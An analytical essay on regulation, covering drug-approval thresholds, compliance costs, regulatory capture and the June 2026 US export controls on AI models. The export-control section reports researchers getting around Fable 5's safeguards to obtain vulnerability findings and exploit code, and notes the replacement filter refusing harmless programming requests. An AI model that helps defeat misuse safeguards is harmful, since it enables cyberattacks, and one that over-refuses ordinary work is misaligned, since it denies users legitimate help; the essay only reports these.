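The usual 2.5% significance threshold was too strict for 20 of the 25 diseases and too lenient for the other five. In the 2019 version, Isakov and colleagues put the best threshold at 23.9% to 27.8% for pancreatic cancer and 1.2% to 1.5% for prostate cancer.

Suppose 100 pancreatic cancer drugs, half of which work, are each tested on 1,027 patients per group. With the usual threshold, the regulator approves about 40 of the 50 working drugs and one useless one. With a threshold of 27.9%, it approves about 49 working drugs and 14 useless ones. Patients gain nine working drugs in exchange for 13 useless ones, which is a good trade if missing a working drug is ten times as bad as approving a useless one.

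The answer depends heavily on the assumptions. Montazerhodjat and Lo used the same figure for side effects in every disease, although some cancer drugs are far more toxic than the average treatment. They also assumed that a drug either works by a fixed amount or not at all. Raising the assumed chance that a pancreatic cancer drug works from 50% to 60% raises the best threshold from 27.9% to 51.2%, which would make a useless drug more likely to pass than fail. The general result, that deadlier diseases justify weaker evidence, is much more reliable than any particular percentage.

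The FDA has moved only partly towards this kind of reasoning. Its recent draft guidance on Bayesian trials treats prior knowledge as information from before the study rather than personal belief, which *Considering some anti-Bayesian arguments in the context of FDA draft guidance* (2026) supports. But the blog post *FDA guidance on Bayesian clinical trials* (2026) expresses some disappointment that the guidance's first design method still keeps a fixed rate at which ineffective drugs pass.

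### Fixed costs, delay and projects nobody starts

Regulators can cause large losses without refusing anything. Carpenter and Ezell (2024) observe in *An FDA for AI?* that most of the cost of drug approval comes from the experiments companies must run beforehand. Such costs are largely fixed, so they take up a larger share of a small firm's revenue. A compliance bill of $500,000 a year is 25% of revenue for a firm that earns $2 million, but only 0.025% for one that earns $2 billion. Grabowski and Vernon found in *Consumer Protection Regulation in Ethical Drugs* that drug innovation became more concentrated in large multinational companies as regulation raised its costs and risks.

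The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect in May 2018, imposed costs on app developers. Developers had to get users' consent to process their data and let users see, correct and erase it. A breach could bring a fine of up to 4% of annual revenue or €20 million, whichever was larger, so a small developer risked a fine many times its revenue.

*GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janßen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022) tracked 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store from 2016 to 2019. When GDPR took effect, more than a third of the available apps left the store, and the rate of new launches fell by 47.2%. The paper explains the different responses with a model in which owners of existing apps know what their apps earn and remove them if compliance would cost more. Developers planning a new app can only guess its revenue, and they launch it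 if the guess exceeds the cost of development. GDPR raised that cost and reduced expected advertising income, so developers dropped ideas that had looked just worthwhile.

The law removed successful apps as well as failures. The number of new apps that reached 10,000 or 100,000 installations within a year fell nearly as much as the number of launches, which suggests that developers could not reliably predict which apps would succeed. Janßen and colleagues estimate that, in the long run, the fall in launches would reduce consumer surplus by 32% and total app use by 30.6%.

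These estimates may be too high. The GDPR applied to any developer with European users, so there was no clear group of unaffected apps for comparison. Any change that Google made to its store at the same time would look like an effect of the law. In a survey of 650 German developers, one in seven had removed an app because of the new requirements and one in eleven had developed an app but decided not to launch it. This confirms both effects but suggests they were smaller, although the survey missed developers who had left the business. Apps also became less intrusive, though this partly continued an earlier trend, and the study doesn't estimate the value of the privacy that users gained.

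A threshold in French labour law offers a cleaner test, because firms on either side of it are otherwise similar. A firm with 50 employees must set up a works council with a budget of at least 0.3% of its payroll, form a health and safety committee and appoint a union representative. Aghion, Bergeaud and Van Reenen (2023), in *The Impact of Regulation on Innovation*, found that the share of firms that innovate drops sharply just below this size. Their data covered 182,347 firms, according to *Regulation and Innovation*, IDP's summary of the study.

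Firms with just under 50 employees might differ from others for unrelated reasons, so Aghion and colleagues also examined how firms responded when demand grew in their export markets. Firms generally innovated more, since they had more customers to gain. Those just below the threshold responded much less, as if they were avoiding growth that would bring them under the extra rules.

Aghion and colleagues estimate that the rules act like a 2.6% tax on profits and reduce innovation across the economy by 5.7%, enough to lower annual growth from 1.7% to 1.6%. They estimate a welfare loss of at least 2.2% of consumption. Most of the loss comes from larger firms innovating less, because they pay the implicit tax on any further growth. However, the rules discouraged only small improvements. Firms still pursued potentially radical inventions, since a big success would easily cover the cost of crossing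 the threshold. The estimate also leaves out whatever workers gained from councils and safety committees.

The loss is hardest to detect when a project never starts. An agency that approves every application may still be too strict if the cost of applying has kept most potential applicants away. Critics of nuclear regulation and occupational licensing make this complaint too. An AI developer just below a legal threshold might put off building a larger model to avoid crossing it.

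### Harms that spread beyond the user

The case for looser drug approval depends on a drug's risks falling mainly on the people who might benefit from it. A patient with pancreatic cancer may reasonably accept a high risk of side effects, because the alternative is probably death. People who live near a laboratory, or who depend on a power grid, do not get that choice when someone else uses a dangerous AI model.

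Harm to people who never take a drug can reverse the result. Suppose such harm made approving a bad pancreatic cancer drug 100 times as harmful. With the same trial, the formula's optimal chance of approving a bad drug would fall from about 28% to 1.3%. The regulator would then refuse about 27% of working drugs, up from roughly 1%, but this would still do less harm than accepting the 28% chance.

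A regulator can also withdraw a drug once it starts harming patients. Withdrawal cannot heal those already injured, such as the children harmed by thalidomide, but it limits how many people are injured. It works only if someone detects the harm. Carpenter and Ezell cite a study of drugs that the FDA approved in 2008, which found that five years later companies had fulfilled only 26 of their 85 commitments to carry out follow-up studies.

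Carpenter and Ezell doubt that this system would transfer easily to frontier AI. Doctors know from long experience how drugs damage the liver or heart, and can estimate how often this happens. Without comparable experience of the most serious AI harms, a regulator would struggle to estimate either the probability or the cost in the threshold calculation. AI harms might also spread from one system or place to another. A drug that fails its trials usually sits harmlessly on a shelf, but someone could steal an AI model and misuse it before any regulator had considered its release.

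The weight these differences deserve depends on the model and the harm. If a company runs a model on its own servers, it can switch off access when users find a fault, much as a drug company can recall a medicine. Once it has published the model's weights, the numbers that determine how the model behaves, anyone can keep a copy and no regulator can recall them all. That makes the argument for accepting some false approvals much weaker, but false refusals still harm people, such as patients who would have benefited from research the model would have made possible. Carpenter and Ezell warn against choosing the most restrictive rule merely because someone can imagine the end of the world.

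## Regulatory capture and how it is detected

A regulator may refuse too many products in good faith. It may also refuse them because established firms want to keep rivals out, or approve dangerous ones because the industry wants to save money. People allege both kinds of capture much more often than they prove them. The most careful studies find officials who are too lenient with the firms they oversee, but disagree about why. In AI policy, there are signs that industry pressure helped weaken some state bills. There is less evidence for the popular claim that leading developers want safety rules in order to shut out competitors.

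### What counts as capture

*Preventing Regulatory Capture* (Carpenter and Moss, 2014) defines capture as an industry deliberately and repeatedly turning regulation away from the public interest and towards the industry's own, either in the text of a law or in the way an agency applies it. The definition requires both that the public loses and that the industry acted to bring that about.

Lobbying is an attempt to influence a rule, and it becomes capture if it succeeds and the public is worse off. Sound technical advice from firms is not capture, and an aviation regulator that never spoke to aircraft engineers would write worse rules. Firms' interests can also coincide with the public's. A ban on lead paint helps companies that already sell lead-free paint, but it also protects children, even if those companies campaigned for it.

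Politicians sometimes use regulation to take money from firms, which the economist Fred McChesney called rent extraction. For example, a legislator might threaten an industry with a costly rule and then collect campaign donations for dropping it. As Carpenter and Moss recount, *The Regulation of Entry* (2002), a study of business start-up rules around the world, concluded that strict rules seemed to benefit mainly politicians and officials. If that is right, the rules cost the firms money, and the firms had not captured the politicians or officials.

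Carpenter and Moss call capture weak if the public is still better off with the regulation than without it, and strong if the public would gain from scrapping or completely replacing it. Suppose a safety rule would bring net benefits of $100 million a year. If lobbying reduces them to $60 million, the capture is weak, and repealing the rule would lose the public that $60 million. If lobbying turns the benefit into a loss of $20 million, the capture is strong, and repeal makes sense.

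Regulatory capture can make rules too strict or too weak. An industry may obtain a licence requirement that keeps newcomers out, or firms may get rules loosened or left unenforced. Carpenter and Moss call the second kind "corrosive capture", and further deregulation would not fix it. After the Fukushima accident, investigators accused Japan's nuclear regulator of having been captured in this way.

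### Why industries might win

In *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971), George Stigler argued that industries generally acquire regulation for their own benefit. A government can fix prices, pay subsidies and keep new firms out, and an industry can offer votes and money in return. His examples included occupational licences and state limits on the weight of trucks. If a rule costs each of 100 million customers $1 a year and gives ten firms $10 million each, every firm has good reason to hire lobbyists, but hardly any customer will spend an afternoon finding out about a $1 loss.

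Sam Peltzman, who had earlier studied drug approval, gave customers some influence in *Toward a More General Theory of Regulation* (1976). In his model, a politician who sets an industry's price loses support from customers as the price rises but gains support from firms as their profits rise. In simplified form, the politician raises the price until

(support gained per extra dollar of profit) × (extra profit from a small price rise) = (support lost among customers).

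The right-hand side is positive, so the extra profit must be positive too. Firms would therefore still earn more if the price went higher, so the politician has set it below the price a monopolist would choose. Capture is a matter of degree here, because the industry gets only part of what it wants.

Jean-Jacques Laffont and Jean Tirole (1991), in *The Politics of Government Decision-Making*, explained capture through hidden information. A legislature relies on an agency because it cannot observe a firm's costs itself. If the agency discovers that costs are low, the legislature can reduce the price it allows, so the firm wants the agency to keep quiet. Let R be the extra profit the firm keeps if officials hide what they found, and k the value to those officials of each dollar the firm spends on favours. Usually k is well below one, because a promised job is worth less to an official than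 it costs the firm. Officials gain by hiding the information if kR exceeds their reward for reporting it.

If R is $10 million and k is 0.1, the favours can be worth up to $1 million to the officials. The legislature can reward honest reports, lower k by restricting gifts and later jobs, or lower R by writing rules that leave less profit at stake. Buying the officials' silence is worthwhile only if nobody else can easily check what they know. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026), a legal paper, describes AI as especially prone to capture because the technology changes quickly, companies know much more than officials do, and a few firms control most of the resources.

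In 1983, Bruce Yandle, an economist who had worked at the Federal Trade Commission, described an alliance of moralists and profiteers. In the American South, Baptists supported bans on Sunday alcohol sales on religious grounds, which gave politicians a respectable reason to pass them. Bootleggers, who sold alcohol illegally, quietly profited because the bans closed the legal shops for a day. But their profits were not evidence that the Baptists were wrong about alcohol.

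### What would prove a case of capture

Carpenter and Moss set three requirements for anyone who alleges capture. First, the accuser must define the public interest in terms that evidence could contradict, and must do so in advance to avoid choosing a definition after seeing who gained. In ProMarket, Carpenter suggests using the aims of statutes that Congress has passed and the courts have upheld. Second, the accuser must show that policy moved away from this standard and towards the industry's interests. Third, the accuser must show that the industry intended this change and acted effectively enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of it.

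Stigler recommended inferring the purpose of a regulation from its effects. The economist Roger Noll objected that every regulation makes some people richer and others poorer, so anyone who looks for winners will find them. Carpenter and Moss give the example of American limits on cotton dust in textile mills. Once the large firms complied, they stopped asking for changes, and the economist W. Kip Viscusi presumed that they now valued the rule as a barrier to newcomers. Carpenter and Moss reply that the rule might equally have lasted because of inertia, public support or the general difficulty of changing American laws.

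In 1892 Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer who soon became US attorney general, wrote to advise a railway president not to seek the abolition of the Interstate Commerce Commission, which supervised the railways. He predicted that the Commission would increasingly take the railways' view and protect them from harsher laws. The letter shows only what one lawyer with a stake in the matter expected to happen, though scholars have often quoted it as evidence that the railways captured the first national regulatory agencies.

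This high standard of proof will miss some real cases, since firms seldom write down a plan to harm the public. Influence through shared assumptions, which the legal scholar James Kwak calls cultural capture, is even harder to document because officials may not notice it. Carpenter and Moss accept the risk of missing cases because they think false diagnoses of capture are far more common than missed ones. Their standard suits historians better than legislators, because a legislature can reasonably restrict gifts and job offers to a new agency's officials without proof that anyone has captured the agency.

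### The Civil Aeronautics Board

Carpenter and Moss think the Civil Aeronautics Board comes closest of any American case to meeting all three requirements. For four decades after Congress began regulating airlines in 1938, an airline needed federal permission to fly a route between states or change its fares. In that time the Board never approved a new trunk carrier (a major interstate airline). *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026), an article on the conservative website Townhall, cites this record as a warning about AI.

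The Board did not control flights within a single state, so economists could use fares on those flights to estimate how much its regulation cost passengers. Pacific Southwest Airlines, which flew only inside California, charged roughly half as much as interstate airlines over similar distances. Good weather and heavy traffic explained some of the difference, but few economists thought they explained most of it.

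It is less obvious that policy moved away from the public interest as Congress had defined it. The 1938 law required the regulator to promote the airlines as well as protect passengers, at a time when many politicians feared that price wars would bankrupt the industry. The airlines also profited less from high fares than one might expect. Since they could not compete on price, they competed with more frequent flights and better meals, and the cost of flying half-empty planes reduced their profits.

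The airlines' trade association had campaigned for the 1938 law, and most of the large airlines later opposed deregulation. Donald Baker, a Justice Department official, told a Senate hearing in 1975 that regulatory agencies had generally used their discretion to favour the firms they were supposed to regulate. Yet Carpenter and Moss conclude that proof of the industry's role "remains elusive". Board members might have protected the existing airlines because they believed that competition would end flights to small towns.

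President Carter made the economist Alfred Kahn chairman of the Civil Aeronautics Board in 1977, and the Board began to allow cheaper fares and more competition. Congress passed the Airline Deregulation Act in 1978, and the Board closed at the end of 1984. If the airlines had controlled the Board as completely as Stigler's theory suggests, they should have been able to save it. Because a separate agency, the Federal Aviation Administration, went on regulating safety, Congress could remove the limits on competition without giving up the rules meant to prevent crashes.

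### Measuring leniency and favours

Bank supervision allows an unusually good test of leniency because many American banks have both a state and a federal supervisor, which take turns examining them on a fixed schedule. In *Inconsistent Regulators* (2014), Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues used this rotation to compare the ratings that the two supervisors gave the same bank, which could not choose its examiner. Comparing different banks would not have shown whether a good rating came from a safe bank or a lenient examiner.

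Lenient supervision can do damage even when the regulator has not been captured. Agarwal and colleagues found that federal examiners downgraded banks almost twice as often as state examiners did. More banks failed where state examiners were more lenient than their federal counterparts, so the federal examiners' strictness probably had some basis. The study found no support for the idea that state examiners were lenient because they hoped for jobs in the banks. It linked the gap to the different weight that state and federal examiners gave to the local economy and, to some extent, to differences in their resources.

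Stronger evidence of favours comes from patents. In *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?* (2018), Haris Tabakovic and Thomas Wollmann studied US patent examiners who later went to work for firms whose applications they had judged. These examiners granted significantly more patents to their future employers, and were more lenient towards other firms that might have hired them. The patents granted because of this leniency received fewer citations from later patents. This counts against the innocent explanation that firms with excellent inventions hire the examiners who understand them best, because excellent inventions should be cited more often than usual.

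Tabakovic and Wollmann reasonably call their results suggestive of capture, but an examiner who hopes for a job may be generous with patents without any encouragement from the firm. To meet Carpenter and Moss's third requirement, a researcher would also need evidence that firms used the prospect of a job to get more patents.

Firms may also hire former regulators for what they know. Sophie Shive and Margaret Forster (2017), in *The Revolving Door for Financial Regulators*, found that measures of financial firms' risk fell after the firms hired people from regulatory agencies. If the firms had been buying protection from supervision, they would more likely have taken greater risks. But the hiring may not have caused the fall, since a firm that has decided to become more cautious might hire a former regulator for that reason.

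These two studies of hiring are compatible. Tabakovic and Wollmann measured how officials behaved before they left government, while Shive and Forster measured what happened at firms after hiring former officials. An official could be too generous to a future employer and still be good at managing its risks. A waiting period between the two jobs would reduce the temptation, but it might also discourage experts from joining the government.

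In the conclusion to their 2014 book, Moss and Carpenter write that compelling evidence no longer supports the older, more extreme diagnoses of capture. The bank and patent studies fit that judgement, since they found that some officials were more lenient than others.

### What experts and news reports show about AI

Most of the AI policy experts interviewed for *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) feared that industry influence would lead to weak regulation or none at all. The paper draws on 17 interviews, conducted in January and February 2024, with government staff, academics and members of think tanks and advocacy groups. Only three interviewees discussed companies using regulation to affect competition. One of them thought AI companies were not trying to build regulatory barriers because they had not made their products commercially successful yet.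 Another thought such barriers were irrelevant when training a model could cost a billion dollars.

Interviewees named agenda-setting as a form of influence in 15 of the 17 interviews, for example when companies frame the debate as a race with China or present their own safety policies as the natural model for a law. Direct advocacy came up in 13, influence over academic research in ten and selective release of information in nine. Few of these channels resemble bribery. A company that pays for a university's computing power may never ask for a particular result, but it can still affect which questions researchers study.

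Most of the interviewees did not think the industry had already captured American AI policy. They disagreed about what the policy should achieve, naming 14 goals, and only preventing harm came up in nearly every interview. This makes the first part of Carpenter and Moss's test hard to meet, because people who value safety may see capture in a rule that people who value innovation consider a success.

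The interviews record the opinions of a small group that Wei and colleagues recruited partly through people they knew. The researchers excluded anyone working for a company that develops general-purpose models, which avoided one bias but left out the people who know most about corporate strategy. The interviews are also dated. Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), a hostile commentary, reports that by December 2026 Anthropic had sold shares to the public at a valuation of about $1.5 trillion. It would now be hard to argue that the leading companies have too little business to protect.

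In *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) listed 27 ways in which companies can capture policy and looked for them in 100 news articles about four events: the final negotiations on the EU's AI Act and the international AI summits in Britain, South Korea and France. They found 249 instances. The most common were attempts to shape public debate, often by arguing that regulation stifles innovation, and evasion of laws such as those on privacy, copyright and competition.

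This study is a useful catalogue of tactics, but it does not measure how much capture there is. Journalists write about conflict, and companies lobby hardest around events like these, so the 100 articles probably contain more attempts at influence than ordinary coverage would. An argument counted as a mechanism of capture may still be true. French labour rules, for instance, do seem to have reduced innovation. A company that breaks a copyright law escapes regulation but does not necessarily change it. To show capture in Carpenter and Moss's sense, a researcher would have to connect particular tactics to a particular rule that left the public worse off.

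### How the state bills changed

The history of American state bills comes closer to providing that connection. California's S.B. 1047 would have required developers to be able to shut their models down completely and imposed duties on companies that supply computing power. Industry strongly opposed it, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. According to CSIS, none of the newer bills in California, New York, Illinois and Michigan includes the shutdown requirement.

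The first version of New York's RAISE Act required outside evaluation, but legislators removed the requirement after fierce opposition. California's legislators added a similar requirement to S.B. 53 in July 2025 and removed it before the bill was final. Both states kept the duties to write and publish a safety framework and to assess and reduce a model's risks. Twenty leading AI companies had already voluntarily committed to similar duties at the Seoul summit in 2024.

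These changes moved the bills towards what the industry wanted, and some of them followed visible opposition. That satisfies part of the test, but there is no agreed standard of the public interest, and the stricter drafts may not have been better laws. Newsom objected that S.B. 1047 singled out the largest models without considering whether people used them in risky settings. Legislators might also have hesitated to require outside evaluations while the methods were immature. Carpenter and Moss add that capture is a less likely explanation when elected politicians openly loosen rules than when an agency quietly stops enforcing them.

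The industry did not win everywhere, since Illinois law requires outside audits. The mixed results seem to fit Peltzman's theory, in which politicians balance competing groups, better than Stigler's, in which an industry gets the law it wants. If capture did occur in California and New York, it was probably weak capture, because a law that requires companies to publish their safety plans is still likely to do more good than no law.

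### The charge of an AI cartel

In September 2026, Dario Amodei proposed in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that leading developers slow down together and admit outside evaluators to their offices. He also asked for a narrow exemption from antitrust law, which forbids competitors from agreeing to limit production, so that companies could discuss safety. According to Townhall, David Sacks, President Trump's former AI adviser, replied that the companies wanted to form a cartel.

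The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* made the fullest version of this charge in October. It argues that large companies can easily afford to comply with regulation while start-ups cannot, and that the real target may be open models, which anyone can download. It also argues that slowing down together would let companies that are losing money cut their spending without fear of a rival overtaking them. The article compares this with nineteenth-century railway cartels, which lobbied for laws requiring railways to publish their rates so that no member could secretly undercut the others.

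Some of this is persuasive. Audits cost a small company a larger share of its revenue, and the developers would save money if nobody else could race ahead. In 2023 OpenAI called for licensing of powerful models, according to CSIS, and licensing is a classic way to keep competitors out. The railway comparison is weaker for safety audits than for an agreed slowdown. Published rates helped a cartel because its members had agreed on prices. An auditor's report on how a company protects its models from theft would not help rivals fix prices. An agreement on how quickly to train new models is more like a cartel, because it would limit what each company produces.

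Critics on the left have accused AI companies of trying to write their own rules. Noah (2026), in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, calls Trump foolish for saying no regulation is needed but warns against leaving the solution to Anthropic and OpenAI. Merchant (2026), in *We cannot under any circumstances let AI firms govern the future*, dismisses Anthropic's draft bill as "a bad joke". The bill could easily be too weak, because it sets a high trigger for government action, worded much like the one in California's law.

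A single law could be too strict on new companies and too lenient on leading ones. One of Wei and colleagues' interviewees, a former congressional staff member, suggested that large companies may want to turn their existing practices into law. They would then avoid new costs while forcing competitors to meet the same standard.

Thresholds are the main answer to the charge that safety laws shut out start-ups. California's heaviest duties apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million, though a company just above that line still bears a heavier burden for its size than the leaders do. A threshold based on computing power alone would protect start-ups less well, because a new company might train a very large model before it earned much. The American Conservative is suspicious of thresholds, noting that a 1930s plan to organise American industry into cartels covered only firms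 with at least 50 employees.

A slowdown could even help smaller rivals. Townhall says that open models trail the best closed ones by about four months. A law that delayed only the most advanced models by three months would shrink that gap to about one month, but one that delayed every developer equally would let the leaders keep their advantage and save money. Critics and supporters of Amodei's proposal therefore need to know which developers it would delay.

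Opponents of regulation have interests too. Wei and colleagues doubt that some companies are sincere when they allege capture, because those companies would benefit from having no rules. Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that invests in AI, announced in 2023 that it would fund political candidates who shared its opposition to what it called misguided regulation. Townhall itself names Meta, which made more than $60 billion in profit last year, as the competitor with the most to lose from federal approval of models. If a company's motive discredits its support for a rule, then Meta's motive also discredits its opposition.

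Groups outside the AI industry might want strict rules to protect their own income. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which opposes a central AI regulator, says that technology companies have rarely lobbied for barriers against competitors in recent decades. It expresses more concern about groups whose income AI threatens, including lawyers, media companies and the healthcare industry. A medical association could, for instance, use fears about safety to keep a reliable diagnostic system off the market.

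By early December 2026 Congress had not passed the kind of law the critics fear, so there was no change in federal policy to test for capture. Anthropic has a motive and has lobbied for its own bill, but nobody has produced evidence that it intends to exclude competitors. Such evidence might be a campaign against exemptions for small firms, or support for a costly requirement that does not improve safety. Wei and colleagues note that many companies support regulation in public but are much less supportive in private, so records of what they ask legislators to delete would be especially useful for detecting corrosive capture.

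Congress can reduce both risks without determining Amodei's motives. Wei and colleagues recommend more technical experts in government, independent funding for research, stricter ethics rules and better access for groups outside the industry. Officials who can test a company's claims themselves are less likely to accept an unnecessary barrier to competitors, or to believe a company that says its model needs no further checks.

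## Mismanagement and how much to ask of an imperfect regulator

Honest officials can make bad decisions even when no company has influenced them. The US government showed several kinds of mismanagement in June 2026, when it forced one company's AI models off the market and delayed another's without publishing a standard for either decision. Every regulator makes some mistakes like these, so the useful comparison is with what courts, markets or a differently designed agency would do instead.

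### What officials cannot know

In *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945), Friedrich Hayek argued that much economic knowledge is local and short-lived. A shipper makes a living by knowing which cargo ships are about to sail half-empty, and no ministry could collect all such facts before they changed. Prices convey some of this knowledge. When tin becomes scarce, its price rises, and users economise without needing to know why it is scarce.

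Hayek was criticising the central planning of a whole economy, and an agency that tests one product needs to know far less than a planner. Market prices also leave out harm to people outside the transaction. His argument is strongest against very detailed rules. For example, an official can check whether a hired team can steal a test file from a developer's servers. But the developer's engineers will usually know better than the official how to stop the theft, and a rule prescribing one method would soon be out of date.

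The Collingridge dilemma, from David Collingridge's *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), is that by the time a technology's harm is clear, firms and customers have built their work around it, so it is hard to change. Collingridge advised favoring decisions that are easy to reverse. A developer follows this advice when it first gives a model to a few partners, as does a legislature when it puts an expiry date on a rule. The advice helps less when nobody can undo an early mistake, for instance after someone has stolen a dangerous model.

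### Too few staff and too many patches

Skilled AI engineers cost roughly $1 million a year each, according to Thomas (2026) in *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI*, and Congress does not let civil servants earn that much. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) describes a draft federal bill that would authorise $100 million a year for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department office that tests AI models. At $1 million each, 100 engineers would use up that whole budget. An agency would not need to pay every employee that much, but it would still have fewer experts than the companies it supervised.

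Bullock argues that a government cannot build this expertise in days or even months, so it should start before the expertise is needed. That is a good reason to set up an agency early, even if most of its rules come later.

Rules also pile up. Ramzanali and Lenhart compare the result to "technical debt", programmers' term for hasty fixes that make later changes to software harder. Legislators usually add a rule after a scandal, but few people campaign to remove an old one. From January 2027, a large developer may have to report the same critical incident to officials in both California and New York. Reporting twice takes little extra work while the two laws are nearly identical, but it will take more if each state amends its own version.

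A law with fixed wording can also be too easy to satisfy. Bullock notes that xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, complies with California's disclosure law by publishing a framework that describes its safety practices only in general terms. Nobody can realistically use that law to make xAI provide as much detail as its competitors. The draft federal bill would fix this by letting the Commerce Department set a minimum quality for such documents, but that would give officials more discretion, which they could use well or badly.

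### Inspecting factories in Gujarat

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2018), in *The Value of Regulatory Discretion*, tested what happens when a rule replaces some of an inspector's judgement. They worked with the pollution regulator in Gujarat, an Indian state with strict emission limits and too few qualified inspectors to enforce them. The regulator could close a plant or cut off its utilities, and it often chose which plants to visit at its own discretion.

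The experiment covered 960 highly polluting plants, according to J-PAL's summary of its design, *The Value of Regulatory Discretion*. The researchers randomly chose 481 of them for extra inspections and left the other 479 as a comparison group. Officials had no say in which plants got the extra visits. Each chosen plant was due one visit in the first quarter of the year and had a 66% chance of another in each later quarter, or about three a year on average.

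Inspections roughly doubled at the plants selected for extra visits, but compliance rose only slightly. Duflo and colleagues suspect that the extra visits were poorly targeted, because inspectors found fewer extreme violators on them than on the visits officials had chosen themselves. Officials using their own judgement visited half of the plants less than once a year and might visit the ones they expected to be dirtiest ten times.

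The researchers modeled how the regulator picks its targets to separate the effect of extra visits from the effect of choosing plants at random. In their simulations, inspections assigned by officials reduced pollution three times as much as the same number of random ones. The model assumes that officials try to cut pollution as much as they can, so its results cannot show how discretion would work where inspectors take bribes.

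The officials also had poor information about which plants polluted most, and Duflo and colleagues found that better monitoring would reduce emissions. Private auditors were little help, since an earlier experiment in Gujarat had found that auditors chosen and paid by the plants often reported falsely low readings.

A rule that every plant must get the same number of visits wastes inspectors' scarce time on clean plants. But if officials can choose freely, they can neglect a dirty plant through ignorance or favouritism, and nobody may notice. A regulator could reserve a small share of its visits for random checks and let inspectors choose the rest. The random visits would catch some polluters that officials had misjudged and let outsiders check how well officials were choosing.

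### The export controls of June 2026

On 9 June 2026, a week after President Trump's executive order on voluntary testing, Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, two versions of the same model. The public got Fable 5, which had strong safeguards against misuse, while a few trusted partners got Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, for defence against cyberattacks. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Amazon researchers then got around Fable 5's safeguards and had it identify several software flaws and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit a flaw.

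In a letter on Friday 12 June, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off access to both models for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality, so within hours it disabled both models for everyone. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) describes this as the first time the government had enforced export controls on access to an AI model.

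The two sides disagree about what happened before the letter. In Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, a senior official says that Anthropic did not take seriously the request to fix the problem. A source close to the company says that officials gave no details and asked Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5 within 90 minutes, and that the company never refused to fix anything.

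Nearly two weeks later, two White House offices asked OpenAI to limit its next model, GPT-5.6, to government-approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) describes this as the first time the government had asked an American company to restrict a model before its launch. OpenAI agreed, and began a limited preview on 26 June. Roytburg and Nolan (2026) report that customers needed government clearance to take part. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) says only that the company had told the government who was taking part, and adds that this kind of process should not become the long-term default.

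Both restrictions ended through negotiation. On 26 June the Commerce Department let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers (Fortune, 2026). The department lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, after Anthropic trained a new filter that blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases. Anthropic also promised to give the government earlier access to future models and to provide staff to help test them.

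OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to the public on 9 July, after more tests by CAISI and what OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called a "collaborative back and forth" with officials, according to Fortune (2026). A source told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that the government had given OpenAI the green light. A White House official replied that "no such permission is required or granted", because the executive order rules out mandatory licensing.

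### The security case for acting

Anthropic itself says Mythos 5 can find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled human experts. With Fable 5's safeguards completely removed, anyone with an account could have used those abilities. David Sacks claimed that the bypass made a "cyber weapon" usable. An official who heard from a credible source that the safeguards were completely gone had to weigh a few weeks of lost access against the risk of irreversible attacks. Even a modest probability of such attacks could justify a short suspension.

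Later evidence makes this particular danger look smaller. Anthropic reports that several less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, found the same flaws, and that every model it tested could write the same exploit code. If so, withdrawing Fable 5 did not reduce what attackers could do. But Anthropic has an obvious interest in this conclusion, and administration officials told Fox Business that the bypass had unlocked the more advanced model's full cyber abilities. The end of the controls does not settle the matter, since the government might have lifted them either because the new filter fixed a serious fault or because the fault had never been serious.

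Officials could have run the same requests through older models before sending the letter. Anthropic complains in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that it had received only verbal evidence of the problem. A regulator with more expert staff might have made the comparison in a day or two and then either dropped the idea or written a much stronger order.

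The order and its settlement also had drawbacks. Anthropic had to withdraw a model it said it had deployed to hundreds of millions of people, and its new filter blocks more harmless requests during ordinary programming. Blocking those requests is a false refusal, but a much smaller one than refusing the whole model.

### A power without a published standard

The Cato Institute objects that the government had no specific statute or threshold limiting it and did not have to publish its reasons or allow an appeal. Cato also warns that a president could use the same power to punish a company whose model seemed politically biased. Emil Michael, the vice chair of the White House's task force on superintelligence, has said that the government would probably use export controls again on a company that does not "cooperate". A company that has heard this may find it hard to refuse an officially voluntary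 request.

Part of this criticism goes too far, because the Commerce Department did cite legal authority and at least one company sued over the order on 23 June. But the authority was a poor fit for the order. According to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, the letter relied on a rule about military-intelligence users from particular countries, such as Russia and China, yet barred all foreign nationals. It is also doubtful that sending a question to a model and reading the answer counts as receiving an export. The Commerce Department has treated cloud computing as a service outside export controls, and the House of Representatives passed a bill in January to extend the controls to remote access.

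Tech Policy Press argued that the legal instrument and the precedent it set mattered more than the dispute with Anthropic. Rozenshtein found the legal basis plausible but called the letter "standardless". He also noted reports that the government had no plans for similar controls on comparable models, while the Secretary of Defense publicly celebrated the order against a company he had already barred from Pentagon work. The later pressure on OpenAI makes a pure vendetta against Anthropic less likely, but OpenAI received a request rather than an order. Without published criteria, nobody outside the government can tell whether it treated the two companies differently because of the risk or because of its relationship with each company.

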